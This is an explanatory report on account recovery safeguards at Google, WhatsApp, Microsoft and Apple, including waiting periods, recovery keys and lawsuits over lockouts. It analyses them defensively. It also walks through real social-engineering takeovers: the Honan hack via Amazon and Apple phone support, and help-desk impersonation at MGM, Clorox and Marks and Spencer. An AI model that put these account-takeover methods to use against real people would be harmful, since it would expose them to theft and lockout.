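| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 711 owners, 7 impostors |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 666 owners, 15 impostors |
| Both | 59% | 1% | 531 owners, 1 impostor |

About 98% of the claimants who pass the middle-name question are owners. A week's wait gives the same percentage if 80 of the 100 attacked owners object. The question turns away 234 of the 900 owners, while the wait turns away none but delays all 900 by a week. If only 10 of the 100 attacked owners object, the wait stops far fewer attackers, and the question becomes the better test despite the lockouts.

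The figures for both questions are roughly the product of the separate rates, as if knowing one answer didn't help an attacker with the other. That may be reasonable for a stranger who guesses common answers, but a relative or someone researching a public figure could know both. In 2008, someone got into the American politician Sarah Palin's Yahoo account by answering questions about her date of birth and where she had met her husband, as Bonneau and colleagues recall in their slides.

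By then, Google had stopped letting new users set up security questions, and in 2015 it said it would never accept an answer alone as proof of ownership. The researchers thought answers could still have some value when combined with other signals.

### Suspicious claimants at other services

After their Google tests, Büttner and colleagues tested LinkedIn, Amazon, Dropbox and the games shop GOG. For each service, they created four accounts and also used at least one older account. They logged in to the new accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks to give each service a record of normal use. In January 2023, they recovered each account once from the usual browser and location, and once through Tor, a browser that hides the user's IP address and that many services treat as suspicious.

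LinkedIn consistently treated the Tor user differently, but only by adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. It showed one to five puzzles, and tended to show more when the connection seemed to come from another continent. Amazon sometimes added a CAPTCHA too, without a clear pattern. Dropbox and GOG showed no sign of adjusting to risk. At all four services, anyone who could read the inbox and solve a puzzle could therefore reset the password on an account with only a password and an email address.

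The researchers rank the extra checks by how hard they are to defeat. CAPTCHAs are the weakest, followed by questions about background details such as old passwords, and then an extra factor that the owner set up in advance. Google used the two stronger kinds. The ranking doesn't include delays, and the researchers didn't report one at any of the other four services.

Stricter checks can also shut out owners. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* quotes researchers from Google and New York University on suspicious logins rather than recovery claims. If an account has a linked phone, Google's system asks for proof from that phone and doesn't let someone who fails choose an easier test. Owners who fail may have to wait until they regain access to a trusted device or network.

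### Newer findings from 2025 and 2026

In *Lost & Found* (August 2025), Rao and Sonkeri tested account recovery at 22 websites. They chose the sites from a ranking of the most visited but skipped the top 13, so they probably excluded Google. Using their own accounts, they compared recovery attempts from familiar devices and locations with attempts from new ones. They found at least one weakness at every site.

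Several of the weaknesses would undermine a waiting period. Some sites didn't alert the owner to every change in security settings, so an owner could miss a takeover. Some left existing sessions open after a recovery, so a thief could stay signed in after the owner reset the password. Where a site didn't limit repeated requests, someone who knew only the owner's email address could keep requesting recovery until the site locked the account, which would keep out the owner as well as the attacker.

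Rao and Sonkeri also criticise recovery codes and links that stay valid for a week, because anyone who gets into the inbox during that time can use them. Google's reset link after a security hold lasts a week. That is defensible, because a claimant who has already waited 30 days may need a few days to notice the email, but it also gives a thief more time to use the link.

Scammers can also abuse alerts. According to Proton's *Scammers are weaponizing Google Account recovery emails* (2026), they combine genuine Google security emails with a call from someone pretending to work for Google. Proton sells a competing email service, but the method it describes closely resembles the call to Griffin two years earlier. Because a genuine alert makes the caller more believable, an owner who reads every email promptly may be in more danger in these cases than one who ignores them. Getting more owners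 to notice alerts therefore doesn't always mean that more attacks are cancelled.

### How many takeovers the delay prevents

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many takeovers Google's security hold prevents. The best-known figures on Google's defences concern logins and do not isolate the effect of making a claimant wait. Google (2013) reported 99.7% fewer compromised accounts than at the 2011 peak and credited measures such as extra questions at suspicious logins. Google (2019) found that adding a recovery phone number could block up to 100% of automated attacks, 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 66% of targeted attacks.

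The recovery studies leave the same gap. Bursztein and colleagues measured how often claims succeeded, without separating owners from impostors. Bonneau and colleagues measured how easily answers to security questions could be guessed and how well users remembered them. Büttner and colleagues tried to recover only their own accounts, so every refusal was a lockout, and their successes are weak evidence of how an impostor would fare. Rao and Sonkeri didn't measure delays.

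Estimating how many takeovers security holds prevent would require the number of impostors who reach a hold, the share that owners stop and the share that would have succeeded without the delay. Comparing long holds with short ones wouldn't be enough, because Google gives riskier claims longer holds, so more takeovers could follow long holds even if every extra day prevented some. To separate the effect of the wait from that of the risk, Google could randomly assign slightly different waits to claims of similar risk and count how many accounts their owners later reported stolen.

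Even without an experiment, Google could learn a lot by recording when objections arrive. If 95% of the objections during 30-day holds came in the first four days, the other 26 days would be hard to justify. Google would have to exclude objections from thieves trying to keep an account, and the data would miss owners who never saw an alert. But the results would give outsiders some idea of r, which they have so far had to guess from an experiment with worthless accounts and from hijackings in 2012.

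## Fixed waits at WhatsApp and Microsoft

WhatsApp and Microsoft each impose a fixed wait on all users, whereas Google varies its delay with the risk. The wait is seven days for someone who can't supply the PIN on a WhatsApp account and 30 days for someone who replaces all the contact details that protect a personal Microsoft account.

### How a hijacker locks the owner out of WhatsApp

A WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number. To set up the app, a person enters the number and then a six-digit code that WhatsApp sends to it by text message or phone call. A number works on only one main phone at a time, so registering it on a new phone signs out the old one. Hijackers often get the code by asking the victim for it. Quick Online Tips' *WhatsApp Hacked?* describes a scam in which the hijacker asks from a friend's stolen account, claiming the code was sent by mistake.

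Two-step verification adds a second secret. WhatsApp's *About two-step verification* describes it as an optional PIN, separate from the code in the text message. Meta's *New account security features for WhatsApp* (2026) announced that a full password would replace the six-digit PIN, and Notebookcheck reported a minimum of eight characters and a gradual rollout. Meta didn't mention any change to the seven-day wait. (Below, "PIN" also covers the new password.)

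If the owner never turned on two-step verification, the hijacker can turn it on and choose the PIN. The owner then controls the phone number, but only the hijacker knows the PIN.

### Who can do what on day 0, day 3 and day 7

To get back into a WhatsApp account, the owner requests a new code and enters it, which signs out whoever is using the account. WhatsApp may then ask for the PIN, and an owner who doesn't know it must wait seven days to get in without it. These steps come from WhatsApp's help text, which is copied in GISSIC's *Información acerca de la recuperación de cuentas de WhatsApp*, a guide from a security research group at an Argentine university.

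| | Owner (has the number) | Hijacker (has the PIN) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, before the owner acts | Has no access | Reads new messages and writes to the owner's contacts |
| Day 0, after the owner enters a new code | Still has no access | Loses access |
| Day 3 | Keeps waiting | Needs another code to return |
| Day 7 | Gets in without the PIN and sets a new one | Has a useless PIN |

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Protecting WhatsApp accounts* points out that on day 3 of the wait, neither the owner nor the attacker can use the account. The owner has in effect frozen it just by showing control of the phone number.

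This freeze may not cover linked computers. Quick Online Tips warns that a computer linked to the account can stay connected after the owner registers again, but doesn't say whether it stays connected while the owner waits for the PIN. If it does, a hijacker who linked a laptop on day 0 could still be reading messages on day 3, and the owner couldn't open the app to disconnect it.

The hijacker can also try to trick the owner into sharing another code. He already knows the PIN, so a single code would let him back in. The owner would then have to sign him out again and probably wait another seven days.

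An owner with a recovery email address on the account may not have to wait, because resetting the PIN by email is instant, according to Kaspersky's *What to do if your WhatsApp account gets hacked*. This presumably fails if the hijacker has replaced the address.

### When the seven days begin

WhatsApp doesn't specify in its help text when the seven days start. When the feature launched, WhatsApp counted from the last use of the account, according to iClarified's *WhatsApp is Rolling Out Two-Step Verification to Everyone* (2017). LastPass' *How to reset WhatsApp password* similarly counts from the last successful connection. But Head Topics' *Panduan Pulihkan Akun WhatsApp Lupa PIN Tanpa Email Pemulihan*, an Indonesian guide, counts from when the phone number was first verified. It adds that reinstalling the app, changing phones or guessing PINs won't shorten the wait.

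The wait's starting point makes little difference after a hijacking, because the hijacker is usually active until the owner signs them out. It matters more to someone who has forgotten their own PIN. If they last used WhatsApp five days before setting up a new phone, they would wait two more days under the 2017 rule and seven under the Indonesian guide's version.

Counting from the last use also resembles Apple's rule, since each time the owner uses the account, the wait before someone could register without the PIN starts again. The messaging app Signal similarly makes someone who has forgotten the PIN on a locked account wait for an "inactivity timer" to expire.

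### Why WhatsApp makes the owner wait

In the example above, the wait only delays the owner, because the hijacker has already lost access. The rule makes more sense when the owner set the PIN.

Suppose Priya has a PIN, and a thief persuades her mobile operator to move her number to his SIM card. He enters the code from the text message, and WhatsApp presumably signs Priya out, just as it signed out the hijacker. But he doesn't know her PIN, so he has to wait seven days. Priya has a good chance of noticing, because her phone has lost mobile service. If the operator restores her number on day 2, she can request a new code, enter it with her PIN and get back in at once. Without a PIN, the thief could have been reading her new messages since day 0.

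WhatsApp can't distinguish this thief from the locked-out owner in the first example, because both control the number and lack the PIN. It therefore makes both wait a week, which is long enough for a mobile operator to return a stolen number to its owner. If the thief still holds the number after that, he gets the account.

A user who has lost their phone number can't recover a WhatsApp account by waiting. *Pasos para recuperar una cuenta de WhatsApp robada* (2025), by Chile's cybersecurity agency, ANCI, says that recovery is impossible without a SIM card for the same number. WhatsApp says it can't deactivate a stolen account on request because it can't check that the number belongs to the person asking.

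### Microsoft's 30 days

Microsoft checks users' identities with "security info", which means their alternate email addresses and phone numbers. According to Microsoft's *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*, replacing all of it at once puts the account into a restricted state for 30 days. During that time, Microsoft notifies the old addresses and numbers in case someone with unauthorised access made the change.

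Someone who made the change can cancel it on the account's security page, but only with access to the old security info. The same page has a separate link for an owner who didn't make the change. Otherwise nobody can shorten the wait, and Microsoft's support agents aren't allowed to change account details.

Most of the account keeps working during the wait. The owner can read email in Outlook.com, open ordinary OneDrive files, sign in to Xbox and buy things from the Microsoft Store. They can't open the OneDrive vault, update their credit card details, change the password or use parental controls. But an owner who had turned on two-factor verification loses access to all of these services until the wait ends or they cancel the change.

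A thief who knows the password of an account without two-factor verification can therefore keep reading its email for a month. The wait protects control of the account much better than its contents. An owner who no longer has the old phone or email address can't cancel the thief's change, and the ban on changing the password stops them from replacing the one he is using. With two-factor verification on, neither the thief nor this owner can get in, much as on day 3 at WhatsApp.

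Requiring the old security info to cancel a change makes it harder for a thief to block the owner's recovery. A thief who has only a Microsoft password can't cancel the owner's change, whereas at Apple a thief can end the owner's recovery request by using a stolen iPad. The rule becomes a problem if the thief's own phone number has been on the account for more than 30 days, because it then counts as the old security info.

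### Removing one sign-in method

Microsoft has also added a 30-day wait for removing a single sign-in method. Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* says that the method keeps working until the scheduled date, and that the account holder can sign in and cancel the removal. If a hijacker removes the owner's phone number, the owner has a month to sign in with it and cancel the removal, compared with a week under Google's grace period for old recovery details.

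The same rule could protect the hijacker's phone number. Microsoft advises owners to remove any method they don't recognise, but mentions no exception to the wait for methods added recently. If there is none, the hijacker's phone could keep verifying sign-ins for a month after the owner asked to remove it. The hijacker could also cancel the removal if still able to sign in. An exception for methods added in the past few days would help, though not against a hijacker who went unnoticed for longer than that.

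### The cost to an owner who has lost everything

An owner who has lost their phone, PIN and recovery email can get back into WhatsApp a week after replacing the SIM card, or sooner if WhatsApp counts the week from the last use. They may lose some messages. iDownloadBlog reported that at launch, registering without the PIN after seven days deleted any messages awaiting delivery, and doing so after 30 days deleted the account and created a new one.

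Microsoft's wait is hardest on owners who turned on two-factor verification and then lost every old contact point. They can't cancel the 30-day wait, and they have no access to their email or files until it ends. According to an answer in the Microsoft forum thread *My account is blocked*, the locked account may also hold the recovery key for BitLocker, which encrypts the disks of Windows computers, so the owner could lose the use of a computer too.

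In the cost model, with a noticing rate of 0.1 a day, the best wait was about 10 days when waiting cost an owner 20 dollars a day. If the owner can still read email and open files, waiting might cost only 2 dollars a day, and the best wait rises to about 33 days. Microsoft's 30 days is therefore close to the best wait for owners who keep most of their access. For an owner with no access, a 30-day wait would make sense only if a takeover cost about 36,000 dollars. The model assumes that the wait prevents the whole loss when an owner objects, which overstates the benefit of waiting if a thief can read the email in the meantime.

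### Predictability

Someone who knows WhatsApp will be unavailable for a week can give clients another number, and someone facing 30 days without email can move urgent correspondence elsewhere. Microsoft shows the exact date when the new security details will take effect.

A published date also helps users notice when a recovery has failed. In *2FA 30 days issue*, a user quoted a message that Microsoft would replace their security info on 28 April 2023. The message was still there on 20 January 2024, almost nine months after that date, and the user couldn't cancel without a phone they no longer had. The thread doesn't establish the cause. But the user could tell from the date that something had gone wrong, whereas a Google claimant who has heard nothing for three weeks may just have a long hold.

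Scammers sometimes offer to speed up a recovery for a fee. If the provider says publicly that nobody can shorten the wait, the account owner has good reason to distrust the offer. Other organisations can also give accurate advice about a published wait. The Swiss national cybersecurity centre (BACS) and *Protecting Yourself From WhatsApp Hijacking*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), both tell victims about the seven-day wait.

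### What an attacker learns from a published wait

The thief who took Priya's number knows he must hold it for seven days, which will probably deter him unless she is somewhere she can't contact her operator. A thief with a Microsoft password learns that replacing the security info would alert the owner and gain him nothing for a month. He may do better to change nothing and read the email quietly, like the hijackers of Google accounts who left the passwords unchanged.

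Publishing the length of the wait helps attackers most when they can choose when to start. In the invented example below, an owner is out of reach for a known number of days and cancels the attack as soon as they return. The attacker starts when the owner leaves. One provider always waits seven days, while the other picks a secret wait at random, with each length from 1 to 13 days equally likely, so the average is also seven.

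| Owner out of reach for | Attack succeeds against fixed wait | Attack succeeds against random wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Never | 33% of the time |
| 8 days | Always | 58% of the time |
| 14 days | Always | Always |

The random wait protects the owner better during the eight-day trip but worse during the five-day one, when a short wait may end before they return. An attacker who can choose among many victims will look for owners on 14-day trips, when keeping the length of the wait secret makes no difference. A published 30-day wait would stop all three attacks, but it would lock honest owners out for much longer.

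Attackers who can trigger a fixed lockout can also use it against the owner. In 2021, Android Authority described how outsiders could keep owners out of their WhatsApp accounts by exploiting the app's limits on wrong login codes and sending false reports to its support team. WhatsApp needed to stop strangers from triggering the lockout, since the attack would have worked even if the time limit had been secret.

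### When a fixed wait is worth its cost

The main objection to a fixed wait is that good evidence doesn't shorten it. In May 2026, Azab offered previous passwords, device details and a record of account activity to get back in sooner (*Account locked due to 30 day security info update*). Microsoft's rule makes no exception for such evidence, even when it comes from someone who is very likely to be the owner. In the earlier comparison with Google's approach, a single wait for everyone cost more than twice as much per claim as waits set by risk.

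That advantage depends on the provider being able to tell owners from impostors. When two people can each receive a code at the same number, WhatsApp has little evidence of which one is the owner, so a fixed wait suits it fairly well. Microsoft can compare years of logins and devices, so the case for making everyone wait 30 days is weaker, especially for owners with two-factor verification who lose all access.

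Microsoft could shorten the wait for people with good evidence of ownership, and keep it predictable, by publishing a short list of reductions. For example, it might cut the wait to ten days for someone who knows an old password and uses a computer that has been signed in for over a year. A thief with the owner's laptop and a leaked password could meet both conditions, so the shorter wait would still have to give the owner time to see the alerts and object.

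## Recovery keys and Google's Advanced Protection

Some users don't want the provider to decide who gets their account back, because an impostor might convince it. Apple lets them replace its standard recovery process with a recovery key, a long secret code that they keep themselves. Google's Advanced Protection programme still lets people recover an account through Google, but with stricter checks.

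### Apple's 28-character key

The owner of an Apple account creates a recovery key on an iPhone, iPad or Mac that is signed in to the account. Creating the key turns off Apple's standard recovery process, including the waiting period. Apple can't supply a lost key, and it warns that an owner who loses access and can't provide the key will be locked out "permanently".

Besides the recovery key, Apple requires an Apple device and a code sent to the owner's trusted phone number. The code keeps out a burglar who has found the key but doesn't have access to the number, but it also locks out an owner who has lost the number. Ines, from the earlier example, would have been worse off with a recovery key, because Apple had only her old phone number and the key would have stopped her from giving a new one through the standard process.

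Losing the key does little harm while the owner still has a signed-in device, because they can use its settings to replace the key or to remove it, which turns standard recovery back on. The danger is losing the key and every device together. People often store recovery codes badly. Apple advises against keeping the key in Notes, iCloud Drive or its Passwords app, since a locked-out owner couldn't open them. Blessing and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which people take a screenshot of a recovery code and the screenshot syncs to the account the code is meant to reopen.

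Apple suggests keeping copies of the recovery key in more than one place and says a trusted relative can hold one. Every copy gives a thief another chance to find the key, but the code sent to the owner's phone number limits what the thief can do with it.

### Apple's two-step verification and the lockouts of 2014

Apple had used recovery keys before, in the two-step verification it introduced in 2013. To manage an account, users needed two of a password, a trusted device and a 14-character recovery key. Apple's support staff couldn't reset the password for them, which closed the telephone support route that attackers had used against a journalist in 2012.

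It also locked out owners. In December 2014, Owen Williams described in The Next Web how Apple had locked his account after someone tried and failed to break into it. He still had his password and his trusted device, but Apple also required the recovery key, which he had mislaid, and its support staff said they couldn't help. He got back in after finding a copy of the key in an old backup.

In 2015, Apple began replacing two-step verification with its current two-factor authentication, which didn't require a recovery key and allowed recovery through Apple after a wait. Apple later brought the key back as an option.

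### Getting into the account and reading the data

Getting back into an account doesn't always let the owner read what is in it. With end-to-end encryption, only the user has the keys that decrypt the data, so the provider can't read it or restore it for someone who has lost those keys. Blessing and colleagues report that users often confuse losing access to an account with losing the encryption keys. On Facebook Messenger, for example, someone who has lost their keys can still log in with their usual Facebook password but can't read their old conversations.

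Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection uses this kind of encryption for most iCloud data. Because Apple can't decrypt that data, it requires users to set up a recovery key or a recovery contact before turning it on, according to Apple's text quoted in *If I am locked out of my iCloud account*, a thread on its user forum. An owner who signs in on a new device may need the key or the contact's help to see their data. If the owner has only a recovery contact and that person has died, they might still regain the account through Apple's ordinary waiting period, but not the photographs.

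People who never turned on Advanced Data Protection can have a smaller version of this problem. Apple and Google both encrypt synced passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords) end to end. Blessing and colleagues explain that the owner usually needs the passcode of an old device to restore them from a backup, and that Apple allows only ten attempts. An owner could therefore wait 30 days to recover a Google account and still not have the passkeys they need to log in elsewhere. Someone who gets back into WhatsApp after seven days may still need a password or a 64-digit key to open an encrypted backup.

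| An Apple user who has lost the password and every device | Access to the account | Ability to read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | After Apple's wait | Most of it, but saved passwords may need an old passcode |
| Advanced Data Protection with a recovery contact | After Apple's wait, or sooner with the contact's help | May need the contact's help |
| Recovery key, which the owner still has | With the key and the trusted number | Yes |
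| Recovery key, which the owner has lost | None | None |

In the last row, the reason for the lockout depends on the owner's settings. If Advanced Data Protection is off, Apple can still decrypt most of the data, and only Apple's own rule keeps the owner out. If it is on, Apple can't decrypt the protected data, even under a court order.

A provider that can restore a user's decryption keys can also misuse them. StartMail, an encrypted email service covered by Blessing and colleagues, lets two staff members working together recover a customer's lost key. This helps customers who have lost everything, but the same two people could secretly read a customer's email.

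### What Advanced Protection changes

Google's Advanced Protection is free and requires users to sign in with a passkey or a security key. A passkey can be on a phone or computer, where the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A security key is a small device that connects by USB or wirelessly. Both resist phishing because they don't respond to login requests from fake sites. Since July 2024, users have been able to enrol with a single passkey (MacRumors, *Google Advanced Protection Program Adds Single Passkey Set-Up Option*, 2024). The programme also checks downloads more strictly and stops unverified apps from reading sensitive data such as Gmail messages.

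Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* recommends the program for people at high risk of targeted attacks and advises organisations such as political campaign teams, activist groups and IT departments to encourage their members to enrol.

Someone who loses their passkey or security key but is still signed in on another device can add a new one there. Someone who isn't signed in anywhere can ask Google to recover the account, which takes "a few days". Google then emails the recovery address with the time they can sign in, and they have to turn Advanced Protection on again afterwards. Google says it takes extra steps to verify the claimant's identity but doesn't say what they are. An owner who has lost every key may still get back in, unlike an Apple user who has lost both the recovery key and every trusted device.

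The wait to recover an Advanced Protection account isn't obviously longer than for other Google accounts. Google's *Fix common issues with 2-Step Verification* says that recovering an ordinary account with 2-Step Verification can take three to five business days, and Google's security holds can last 30 days. Any extra protection during recovery therefore probably comes from the identity checks. More owners may also need recovery under Advanced Protection, because someone who loses a security key can use only a backup security key in its place, whereas other users can use backup codes, so a spare key is worth keeping somewhere safe.

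Advanced Protection can also depend on the security of an Apple account. Google warns that if someone restores an iPhone's iCloud backup to a new device, that device will be signed in to the owner's Google Account. An impostor who gets through Apple's recovery process might therefore reach the Google account without facing Google's checks. Google recommends protecting the iCloud account with security keys too.

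### Whether opting out is safer

An Apple recovery key stops impostors from using the standard recovery process but makes some lockouts permanent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely takeovers and permanent lockouts are. The figures below are illustrative guesses, like those in the cost model.

Suppose that 1 in 100 owners loses their password and every device in a given year. With standard recovery, each waits ten days at a cost of 20 dollars a day, or 200 dollars. Those who set up a recovery key get back in at once if they still have it, and otherwise permanently lose an account worth 10,000 dollars to them. A takeover costs 5,000 dollars, as before.

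| Chance that the key is missing when needed | Extra lockout cost per user per year | Yearly risk of takeover through standard recovery at which the key breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | 0% |
| 10% | $8 | 0.16%, or 1 in 625 |
| 30% | $28 | 0.56%, or about 1 in 180 |

At 2%, the time saved by skipping the wait exactly offsets the permanent lockouts, so any reduction in takeovers is a gain. But few people are likely to store their keys that carefully. Blessing and colleagues cite a survey of 281 users of Tutanota, an encrypted email service, in which only 14.8% had saved their recovery code in more than one place. About 12% thought the company could help if they lost the code. Tutanota's customers chose a service known for privacy, so the general public would probably do worse. Blessing and colleagues favour giving users more recovery options over making them keep their own decryption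 keys.

At 10%, the key is worthwhile only for someone whose risk of takeover through standard recovery is above 0.16% a year. Google's old figure of nine manual hijackings a day per million active users is about 0.33% a year, mostly through phishing rather than recovery. That figure is from a different provider, but judging by it, an ordinary user with one paper copy of the key is probably better off with standard recovery. The key makes more sense for a politician or someone known to hold a lot of cryptocurrency, because an attacker may spend weeks trying to get into their account.

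The example is too favourable to standard recovery because it assumes that every honest owner gets back in after ten days. Forum posts about missing calls and repeated waits show that some don't. If those owners eventually gave up on their accounts, the key would be more attractive.

### When a thief sets the key

A recovery key can also harm someone who never chose to use one. If a thief with the owner's phone and passcode can create a key, the thief can turn off standard recovery and permanently lock the owner out. Michael Mathews, a technology executive from Minnesota, says this happened to him.

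According to his complaint, thieves picked his pocket in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 23 December 2023, took his iPhone and locked him out of his accounts within minutes. He alleges that anyone with a device and its PIN can create a recovery key or replace an existing one. If so, setting up a key beforehand would not have protected him. He says he gave Apple proof of his identity and ownership, but the company refused to let him back in.

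Mathews sued Apple in January 2024. On 20 December 2024, Judge Jon Tigar ruled that much of the case could continue (FindLaw, *Matthews v. Apple, Inc*). He had to treat the allegations as true at this stage, so he didn't decide whether the recovery key worked as Mathews claimed or whether Apple had broken the law.

Apple argued that the thieves had caused the harm, but Tigar replied that Mathews was suing over Apple's refusal to return his data after the theft. Apple also said it had done nothing to deprive him of the data. The judge held that Apple had done enough to support a claim of conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping another person's property) by running a security system that kept Mathews from his own data after criminals had stolen it. He also let the claims of trespass to chattels, civil theft, unjust enrichment and unfair business practices proceed. He dismissed others, including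 invasion of privacy and emotional distress, but allowed Mathews to amend them.

Apple also relied on terms of service that it said excluded liability for data lost through the acts of others. The judge declined to consider them because Mathews disputed their authenticity and his complaint didn't depend on them. The terms could still matter later in the case.

Mathews wants Apple to return two terabytes of data and pay at least 5 million dollars in damages, according to *Landmark Data Access Case Against Apple*, published by his lawyers at Kutak Rock. The order doesn't mention Advanced Data Protection. Apple could decrypt most of the data if that feature was off, and could return it by making an exception to its recovery-key rule. If the thieves had turned the feature on, Mathews might not get his photographs back even if he wins.

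Kutak Rock's *Partner Jon Breyer Represents Client in Suit Against Apple* (2025) reported in February 2025 that Mathews had amended his complaint, that the case was moving to the exchange of evidence, and that he had closed his consulting business because he lacked its data. The firm also said it represented other locked-out Apple customers. In June 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Apple user's emotional-distress claim over the process for resetting recovery keys, according to Mealey's *Emotional Distress Claim Over Hacked Apple Account Again Survives Dismissal* (2025).

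Another user, named Yang, filed a similar complaint in March 2024. According to Communications Litigation Today's *Apple User Sues to Recover AppleID Access After His Account Was Hacked* (2024), Yang said in the complaint that Apple's Stolen Device Protection "may substantially reduce" the number of theft victims who are permanently locked out, but that some customers would still need Apple's help.

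Apple could also impose a waiting period on new recovery keys. For example, it could keep standard recovery available for 30 days after someone creates or replaces a key, and let any request still pending at that point finish. Google and Microsoft already delay some changes to recovery details. An owner who had just created a key would be as exposed to impostors as before for another month. Apple would also need to stop treating activity on a phone reported stolen as an objection to a recovery request, or the thief could keep cancelling the owner's requests until the 30 days ran out.

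## Help-desk resets that bypass recovery safeguards

A waiting period protects an account only if it applies to every way of recovering the account. Many companies also let support staff change a password, phone number or second factor when a caller asks. These help-desk resets usually take effect immediately, so an impostor who persuades a support agent can avoid the days-long wait in which the owner could cancel a recovery request.

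In the cost model, with r at 0.5, a wait of 5.3 days lets through about 7 of every 100 impostors. Suppose the provider also runs a telephone help desk, and half the impostors who call succeed. If 20 of the 100 call, 10 get in through the help desk and about 6 of the other 80 get in after the wait, for a total of about 16. Lengthening the wait to ten days cuts the total to about 11, but honest owners wait almost twice as long. If all 100 learn to call, 50 get in regardless of the length of the wait.

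### The attack on Mat Honan

On 3 August 2012, hackers took over the Apple, Google and Twitter accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at Wired. They wanted his three-character Twitter name. One of them explained the method after Honan agreed not to press charges, and Honan published it in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012).

The hackers found Honan's Gmail address on his website. When they entered it on Google's recovery page, Google showed them enough of his backup address to guess the rest. The backup address ended in me.com, so he had an Apple account. Apple's telephone support would reset an account for a caller who gave the email address, the billing address and the last four digits of a payment card. Honan's billing address was in the public registration record for his website.

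The hackers got the card digits from Amazon. They first called to add a payment card to Honan's account, and Amazon asked only for his name, email address and billing address. Then they called again, said they had lost access, and gave the number of the card they had just added. Amazon accepted this as proof of identity and let them add a new email address, which they used to reset the password. They could then see the last four digits of Honan's real cards in the account.

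Amazon mistakenly verified the caller using information the caller had added on the previous call. Google now waits up to a week before it lets people use some new recovery details, and a similar rule at Amazon would have kept the second call from working for days.

At 4:33 pm, one of the hackers called Apple and said he couldn't get into his email. He failed Honan's security questions, but Apple gave him a temporary password anyway. Apple emailed a confirmation of the reset to the inbox the hackers now controlled, and they moved it to the trash. Within about half an hour of the call, they had changed Honan's Google and Twitter passwords and started erasing his phone, tablet and laptop to keep him from getting back in.

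Honan reached Apple at 5:10 pm and spent 90 minutes on the phone. He couldn't answer the security questions because the agent had misheard his name and was looking at the account of a "Mr. Herman". Earlier that afternoon, the same support service had given a stranger access to Honan's account. Apple had a record of the stranger's call, but the agent didn't mention it until Honan asked. Two callers claiming the same account within an hour would have been a good reason to freeze it.

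Apple said its staff had not completely followed its policies. But its support staff told Honan twice that weekend that the billing address and card digits were enough to get into an account, and Wired got into another account the same way the following Monday. Apple then suspended password resets by phone for 24 hours, according to The Escapist's *Hackers Use Amazon to Crack Apple Users' Clouds*. Honan recovered his Google account through Google's online tools, but he told NPR (2012) that he hadn't found any of the data from his laptop, including a year and a half of photographs of his daughter.

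### MGM Resorts

A company's help desk can also reset its employees' accounts, including those of employees who control other people's access. In August 2023, Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, warned that callers were persuading help desks to reset every second factor on the accounts of "highly privileged users". Okta told TechTarget that there were four victims between 29 July and 19 August, including the casino company Caesars, and that its rival MGM Resorts became the fifth soon afterwards.

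MGM has not confirmed what information the caller had to give its help desk. A former employee told Bloomberg that a password reset required only a name, an employee number and a date of birth, according to The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). MGM declined to comment. The well-known claim that a ten-minute call was enough to breach the company comes from vx-underground, a website that collects malware, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing*. MGM has also not said what the help desk reset, although Okta's warning suggests that it was an administrator's second factor.

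MGM shut down its systems to contain the attack, and digital room keys, slot machines and cash machines stopped working. In a regulatory filing, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the disruption would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, and reported less than $10 million in other costs, such as consulting and legal fees. The attackers also took customers' names, contact details and dates of birth, and some Social Security and passport numbers. MGM had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud, but an impostor could use such details to answer another company's security questions.

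Caesars traced its breach to attackers who deceived an outside IT support company. Lubin (2025) reported in *Now you see me* that a 17-year-old from Chicago appeared in juvenile court in September 2025, accused of taking part in the casino attacks.

### Clorox's complaint against Cognizant

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023. In July 2025, it sued Cognizant, the IT services company that had run its help desk since 2013. Clorox alleges that the help-desk agents gave a caller access to its network without checking the caller's identity.

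Clorox says it gave the agents a procedure to follow. According to Cognitive Business News' *Clorox sues IT provider Cognizant for 380 million USD over 2023 cyberattack*, agents had to send callers to a self-service password tool or confirm their user ID and their manager's name. After any reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. Partial transcripts in the complaint show agents resetting passwords without asking for these details (Carrier Management, 2025). In one call, the hacker says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to give him one.

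The alleged resets also covered second factors and phone numbers, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Changing the phone number is especially dangerous because later login codes and security calls go to the attacker.

Clorox's procedure might not have stopped a well-prepared caller. People often list their employer and job title online, which makes a manager's name easy to work out, and user IDs may follow a pattern. The emails to the manager were a better safeguard, but agents were supposed to send them after the reset, when the attacker could already be inside the network.

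Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage, and also accuses Cognizant of handling the attack incompetently, according to CPO Magazine. Cognizant called Clorox's security "inept" and said Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's allegations are true.

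### Marks and Spencer

Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, said attackers entered the company's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they hadn't simply asked for a new password but had appeared "as an individual, with their details", and that the entry partly involved a third party. He didn't name the third party, list the details or say what anyone had reset. His evidence therefore supports a general warning about impersonation better than it supports any particular change to help-desk procedures.

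Marks and Spencer noticed the intruders two days later and told the public on 22 April. It shut down many of its systems to protect them and took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). The company estimated the lost profit at 300 million pounds before insurance and other savings, which it expected to offset up to half of the loss.

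Norman told the MPs that about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on the company's systems, and that an attacker had to be lucky with only one of them. A company of that size can't rely on every support agent recognising an impostor.

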